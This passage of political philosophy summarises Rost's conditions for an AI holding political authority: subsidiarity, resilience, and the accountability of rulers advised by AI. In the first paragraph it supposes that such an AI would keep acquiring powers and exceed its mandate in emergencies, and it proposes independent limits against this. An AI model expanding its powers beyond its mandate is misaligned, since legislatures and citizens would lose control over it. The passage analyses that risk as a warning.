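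Rost also thinks the AI would keep acquiring new powers. Under the European Union's principle of subsidiarity, decisions should stay at the lowest level that can make them effectively. In 2012 twelve national parliaments invoked it against a proposed EU law on the right to strike, and the Commission withdrew the proposal, though it denied that their objection was the reason. An AI that did everything better than a parliament could always argue for taking on more. Legislatures might hand over tasks one by one, or let the AI exceed its mandate in an emergency and approve this later. Rost thinks an independent body enforcing clear limits might prevent this. People can also answer, as Raz would, that running their own schools matters more to them than having the best-run schools.

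The last condition is resilience. If a single AI did the job and failed, everything that depended on it would fail too. Rost suggests using several systems that check one another. They would need to differ enough not to make the same mistakes.

Rost considers the objection that conditions taken from democratic and republican theory were bound to count against an AI ruler, and replies that existing institutions get mixed results on them. This shows that the conditions do not rule out every authority, but it would not persuade someone who judges authority only by results. Rost also treats each condition as necessary, while admitting that no existing institution meets all six perfectly. If people weighed the conditions together, as Buchanan and Keohane weigh theirs, an AI with a narrow job and easily checked results might have a modest claim to authority.

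People could understand a dominant human ruler perfectly and still be unable to remove him, so comparable minds are not enough for oversight. If he also followed advice from an AI that he could not assess, neither he nor his subjects could explain his decisions. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that an AI's decisions would lack legitimacy without due process even if they were correct. The same would be true of decisions that a human signed on an AI's advice. To hold such a ruler to account, his subjects would need to be able to examine his AI as well as question him.
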